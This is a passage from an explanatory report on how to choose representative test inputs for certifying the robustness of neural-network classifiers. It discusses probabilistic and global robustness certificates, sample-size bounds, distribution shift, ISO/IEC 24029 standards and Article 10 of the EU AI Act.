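The failure rates come from one set of tests, and only the weights differ between the two places. A pooled sample from the southern city could not have given the northern figure. Separate results for each condition are therefore more useful than a pooled result when the conditions are known and only their frequencies change.

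The method soon becomes impractical with cells instead of three broad conditions. Ten input features with ten intervals each give ten billion cells. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that scalability and the lack of labelled data are serious difficulties. Using a few broad conditions keeps the numbers manageable and reduces the need for a sampling criterion, but the tester still needs one because "night" covers a wide range of photographs and the sample must represent them.

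Conditions also combine, so five attributes with four values each, such as four kinds of weather and four levels of light, give 1,024 combinations. A tester can include every pair of values from different attributes with as few as 16 well-chosen combinations, but may then miss a failure that happens only when rain, darkness and a dirty lens occur together.

A test set can also include many people from each of two groups but nobody who belongs to both. For example, a medical test set with 1,000 women and 1,000 patients over 70 contains no women over 70 if all the patients over 70 are men. Testing more groups also makes it more likely that at least one confidence interval misses the true value. With 20 groups and a separate 95% interval for each, the chance that all 20 intervals contain the true values is only about 36% if the groups' samples are independent. Using 99.75% intervals would restore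 an overall confidence of about 95%, but each interval would be wider.

### Building the input distribution into the definition

Another approach is to make the distribution of use part of the definition of robustness. *Robustness of Neural Networks* proposes such a condition, in which x and x′ are two independent draws from the input distribution, F is the vector of scores and L is a constant:

P( ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α

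This version of probabilistic robustness needs no list of test inputs and no uniform distribution over a ball, because x and x′ both come from real inputs. To check it, the paper proposes an algorithm that joins two copies of the network, finds regions of input pairs that may violate the condition, and then samples those regions to estimate their probability. The paper reports no tests of the algorithm.

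The condition gives rare inputs even less weight than ordinary sampling does. Suppose 90% of inputs fall into one cluster and 10% into another, and two inputs are within ε of each other exactly when they are in the same cluster. Two independently drawn inputs are both in the large cluster with probability 0.81 and both in the small one with probability 0.01. The small cluster supplies only about 1.2% of the close pairs, so a model could fail on every one of them and still satisfy the condition at α = 0.02.

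The problem is worse for photographs, because two independent photographs are almost never within a small ε of each other. A dataset therefore contains hardly any pairs to test, and someone has to write the distribution down as a formula or a program. The paper expects that the distribution will often be unknown. In that case it suggests using a standard one and argues that the result is still informative. That is doubtful for images, since standard distributions mostly produce noise.

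Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, try to supply the missing program. They want a distribution that meets three conditions:

- It concentrates on inputs that people would find meaningful.
- It overlaps as little as possible with the true boundaries between classes.
- A computer can quickly draw many samples from it.

They recommend a probabilistic program, which builds an example of a given class through a series of random choices. For example, a program for a handwritten 7 could pick the length of the top stroke, then the angle of the long one, then the thickness of the pen. An expert decides which choices the program makes and how they depend on each other, and the program learns the probabilities from real examples.

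The test draws inputs from the program and estimates, for each one, what share of the surrounding ball violates the robustness condition. The resulting *cumulative robustness curve* shows, for each tolerance t, the share of inputs for which at most a fraction t of the ball fails. At t = 0.001, a value of 97% means that 97% of the program's inputs keep their class on at least 99.9% of the ball. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 inputs are enough to estimate one such value to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, provided the estimate for each ball is accurate.

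The share of a ball where a competing class outscores the reference class can be extremely small, so Li and colleagues approximate it. In a small ball, the best competing class's score minus the reference class's score is roughly normally distributed. If this difference has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1, the competing class scores higher in about 0.003% of the ball. Li and colleagues correct these estimates with multi-level splitting, the method Webb and colleagues used, which is too slow to run on every input.

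The first and third conditions are sensible, but the second makes the test easier than real use. Some people write a 4 that looks like a 9, and a program that avoids the boundary between the two classes will rarely produce one. Li and colleagues need this condition because, without it, even an excellent classifier would have inputs with adversarial examples nearby. A good result therefore holds only for clear examples of each class.

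### Covering every likely region

A useful criterion is that a test set contains at least one input from every region whose probability is at least some threshold, such as 0.01%. If inputs vary continuously and regions can have any shape, no finite test set meets this criterion, because the untested inputs together form a region with probability 1. The criterion therefore has to specify which shapes count.

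Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, do this by reducing each input to two numbers, its robustness radius r(x) and the model's confidence conf(x). Each input is then a point in a plane, with radius on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. In the confidence-based definition of global robustness, a counterexample is an input with a confidence of at least κ and a radius below ε, so all counterexamples lie in an upper-left region of the plane.

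For a chosen family of regions, an ε-net is a set of points with at least one point in every region whose probability is at least ε. Here α replaces that ε, because ε already denotes the radius. Blohm and colleagues use the family of all corner regions, one for each pair (ε, κ). If the test inputs form a net for this family and none of them lies in a given corner region, the probability of that region is below α.

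A sample of s independent draws is a net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ (2 / (α ln 2)) × ( ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sα/8)) )

The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. The 2 in front of ln(2s) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the corner regions, which is the largest number of points from which the corners can pick out every subset. They can do this for two points if one has both the larger radius and the higher confidence. They can't do it for any three points, because a corner that contains the point with the largest radius and the point with the lowest confidence also contains the third.

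In the proof, the chance of missing a particular corner of probability α falls exponentially as s grows. The number of ways corners can divide 2s points is at most (2s)², which grows much more slowly, so a large enough sample is unlikely to miss any corner of that probability. The number of pixels, the number of classes and the design of the network affect only where the points land in the plane. Photographs of 150,528 numbers therefore require no more test inputs than 784-pixel digits, although computing each radius takes longer.

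With α = 0.0001 and δ = 0.005, the formula gives 989,534 images. For the same α and δ, a tester who fixed a single pair (ε, κ) in advance would need only about 53,000 images without a failure. The larger sample covers all pairs, so the tester can wait until after seeing the results to choose a pair for which the test found no counterexample.

Since α is a share of all inputs, it may be a large part of the confident ones if those are rare. Blohm and colleagues therefore also require at least a share p_min of inputs to reach the confidence κ. Less than α/p_min of these inputs then have a radius below ε, which is 1% for p_min = 0.01. They check p_min on the same images, with another 0.5% risk of error, so the whole guarantee holds with 99% confidence. In a sample of 989,534 images, the guarantee covers values of κ up to the level that about 13,100 of the images exceed.

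The sample also gives a lower limit for the radius of a new input, namely the smallest radius among test images that were at least as confident. For example, suppose four test images have these values:

| Confidence | Radius |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |

For a new input with a confidence of 0.65, the limit is 0.02, the smallest radius in the last three rows. As confidence rises, the limit goes up in steps, here from 0.01 to 0.02 to 0.05. The probability that a new input's radius is below its limit is less than α times the number of steps. The curves in the experiments had at most 60 steps, so this probability is less than 0.6% at α = 0.0001.

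### How well the guarantee held

Blohm and colleagues ran 230 trials on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In most of them, they used an attack to measure the radii of 989,534 images. In the others, they used a verifier, which is slower, so they relaxed α to 0.0025 and p_min to 0.05, which reduced the number of images needed to 31,635. They then checked the resulting limits on 10,000 separate test images.

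The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of the 230 trials. The other 19 trials failed, whereas a 1% risk of error per trial should lead to at most two or three failures. Blohm and colleagues suggest that some parts of the data differed from the test set. For one small MNIST network, five of the six failures came from the same part of the data. Setting such cases aside leaves 5 failures in 180 trials, or 2.8%. This explanation is plausible, but a user of the method wouldn't know in advance which part of the data to set aside. Some failures may also be due to chance, because only about 100 test images remain at the highest confidence levels, and two with low radii are enough to exceed 1%.

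A more basic problem is that the samples were not independent draws from the distribution of use. A fifth of each network's training data was left for sampling (10,000 images for CIFAR-10), and Blohm and colleagues added Gaussian noise to these images to get enough samples. A sample of 989,534 therefore contains about 99 noisy copies of each photograph. If a kind of photograph is missing from the 10,000, it is also missing from the copies. By the formula, 10,000 independent images would support only an α of about 0.007, and the bound for the most confident 1% of inputs would be 72% instead of 1%. The checks on test images suggest that the true failure rates were usually far below 72%, but the theorem does not prove this.

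The method is also limited by whatever measures the radii. In the trials that used an attack, the guarantee applies only to what that attack will find on new inputs. Blohm and colleagues tested several networks only with the attack, including the largest, which has 9.5 million parameters.

### When the sample comes from a slightly different distribution

Blohm and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for samples from the wrong distribution. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the distribution that produced the sample and the one met in use. If the sample contains no counterexample, the share of confident inputs in use with a radius below ε is less than

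(α + Λ) / (p_min − Λ)

The numerator grows because the failures may be more common in use by up to Λ. The denominator shrinks because confident inputs may be rarer by the same amount. With α = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, the bound rises quickly:

| Λ | Bound on the share of failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 12% |
| 0.002 | 26% |
| 0.005 | 102%, which is no guarantee at all |

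A Λ of 0.005 is a tiny shift. At the pneumonia hospital, it takes only a rise in the share of sick patients from 10% to 10.5%. The bound is less sensitive to shift at confidence levels that many inputs reach. With p_min = 0.4, the same shift raises the bound only from 0.03% to 1.3%. The bound still gives no guarantee for the rise from 10% to 40%, where Λ is 0.3.

The theorem cannot justify the experiments with noisy copies either. Each pixel of an ordinary image has one of 256 brightness values, and an image with Gaussian noise almost never has only those values. The total variation distance between the two kinds of image is therefore practically 1. However, the proof needs only the distance between the two distributions of points in the plane, which is never larger and may be much smaller. A developer could estimate that distance from unlabelled inputs in use, since neither the radius nor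 the confidence depends on a label. But a developer with enough of those inputs could use them as the sample instead.

### Would known inputs make the model unnecessary?

Someone can know all of a model's inputs without knowing the correct answers. A hospital with an archive of a million unlabelled X-rays knows every input and may still want a model to find the cases of pneumonia. Izza and Marques-Silva overlook this distinction when they object to testing a finite set on the grounds that nobody would need a machine-learning model if the inputs were known.

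The criteria above also require much less than a complete list. The staff can draw 1,000 of next month's X-rays at random if they have access to the images as they arrive. The resulting interval also applies to the images that nobody checked. The objection is stronger against someone who tests a fixed set and gives no reason to expect the inputs in use to resemble it.

Izza and Marques-Silva's worry that the assumed distribution may be wrong is harder to answer. A hospital can check its assumptions by drawing a new sample every month, but no criterion for choosing test inputs lets it check them against next year's patients in advance.

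### Representative data in standards and law

The published standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC 24029-2, relies on domains. A domain is a set of possible inputs that someone describes by attributes of the environment. For a system that captures faces, the attributes might be that a face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels and that more than 70% of it is visible. ISO (2023) requires clearly defined attributes but only recommends that training data be representative of the data expected in use. (In ISO's vocabulary, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.)

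Under the ISO standard, a stability criterion has to hold throughout a domain, not just on a training or validation set. Checking the whole domain would avoid the question of whether a sample is representative, but if a domain contains inputs of several classes, the model's output has to change somewhere in it. ISO therefore describes the criterion as well suited to domains where the expected answer is known to be similar. A developer who wants to cover a whole application has to split it into such domains, and nobody knows how to describe these domains completely for photographs.

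A companion standard on statistical methods, ISO/IEC 24029-3, is still a draft. ISO records that voting on it closed in April 2026. In the draft, ISO (2025) requires an organisation to define the intended domain of use, and to cover it as far as possible with data sets that are "complete and representative". The draft describes three kinds of test data:

- a single set that resembles the data expected in use, which testers can then alter automatically;
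- pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition under test, such as the same sentence with and without background noise;
- two separate sets, one from normal and one from abnormal conditions, whose main difference is the condition under test.

In the last two kinds, the normal inputs have to represent the intended domain. Testers also have to check meaningful combinations of disturbances. Once a system is in use, its operator has to collect representative data regularly and test the system against the same thresholds as before.

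In one of the draft's examples, a speech recogniser designed for a population that is half male and half female is used where 80% of speakers are male. Suppose its accuracy is 96% for men and 90% for women. Overall accuracy rises from 93% to 94.8%, but would have fallen to 91.2% if 80% of the speakers had been women. In either case, the original test set still covers both groups, but not in the right proportions. A developer who kept separate results for the two groups can work out the new figure without another test.

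The draft does not define "representative" or set a minimum sample size, and leaves the organisation to document and justify its choice of data. Its decision rule also ignores sampling error. A system counts as robust if its measured performance drops by less than a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the threshold is 2 percentage points, and accuracy is 95% on 1,000 normal inputs and 93.5% on 1,000 separate abnormal ones. The system passes with a drop of 1.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −0.5 to 3.5 points. A rule that required the whole interval to lie below the threshold would be safer.

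The main legal rule on representative data is Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems. Paragraph 1, in the version on Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data. In the 2024 wording, paragraph 3 requires these data sets to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's purpose, and to have appropriate statistical properties for the groups of people concerned. Paragraph 4 requires them to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. The article doesn't specify how to balance these groups and settings against the proportions met in use, or how much data is sufficient.

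Before the 2026 amendments, Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a reference to Article 10(5) elsewhere in the Act now points to a new Article 4a. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the permission now extends to providers and deployers of AI systems in general, if the processing is strictly necessary. This makes subgroup coverage easier to check, because a developer cannot tell whether a test set covers an ethnic group without knowing which people belong to that group.

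Article 10 will apply from the same dates as Article 15, in December 2027 and August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the European Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 for some products if other EU law protects people at least as well. Legal 500 points out that a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells a diagnostic model to private clinics in July 2028 and never redesigns it may therefore never have to meet Article 10, even if the clinics' patients come to differ greatly from those in the test data.
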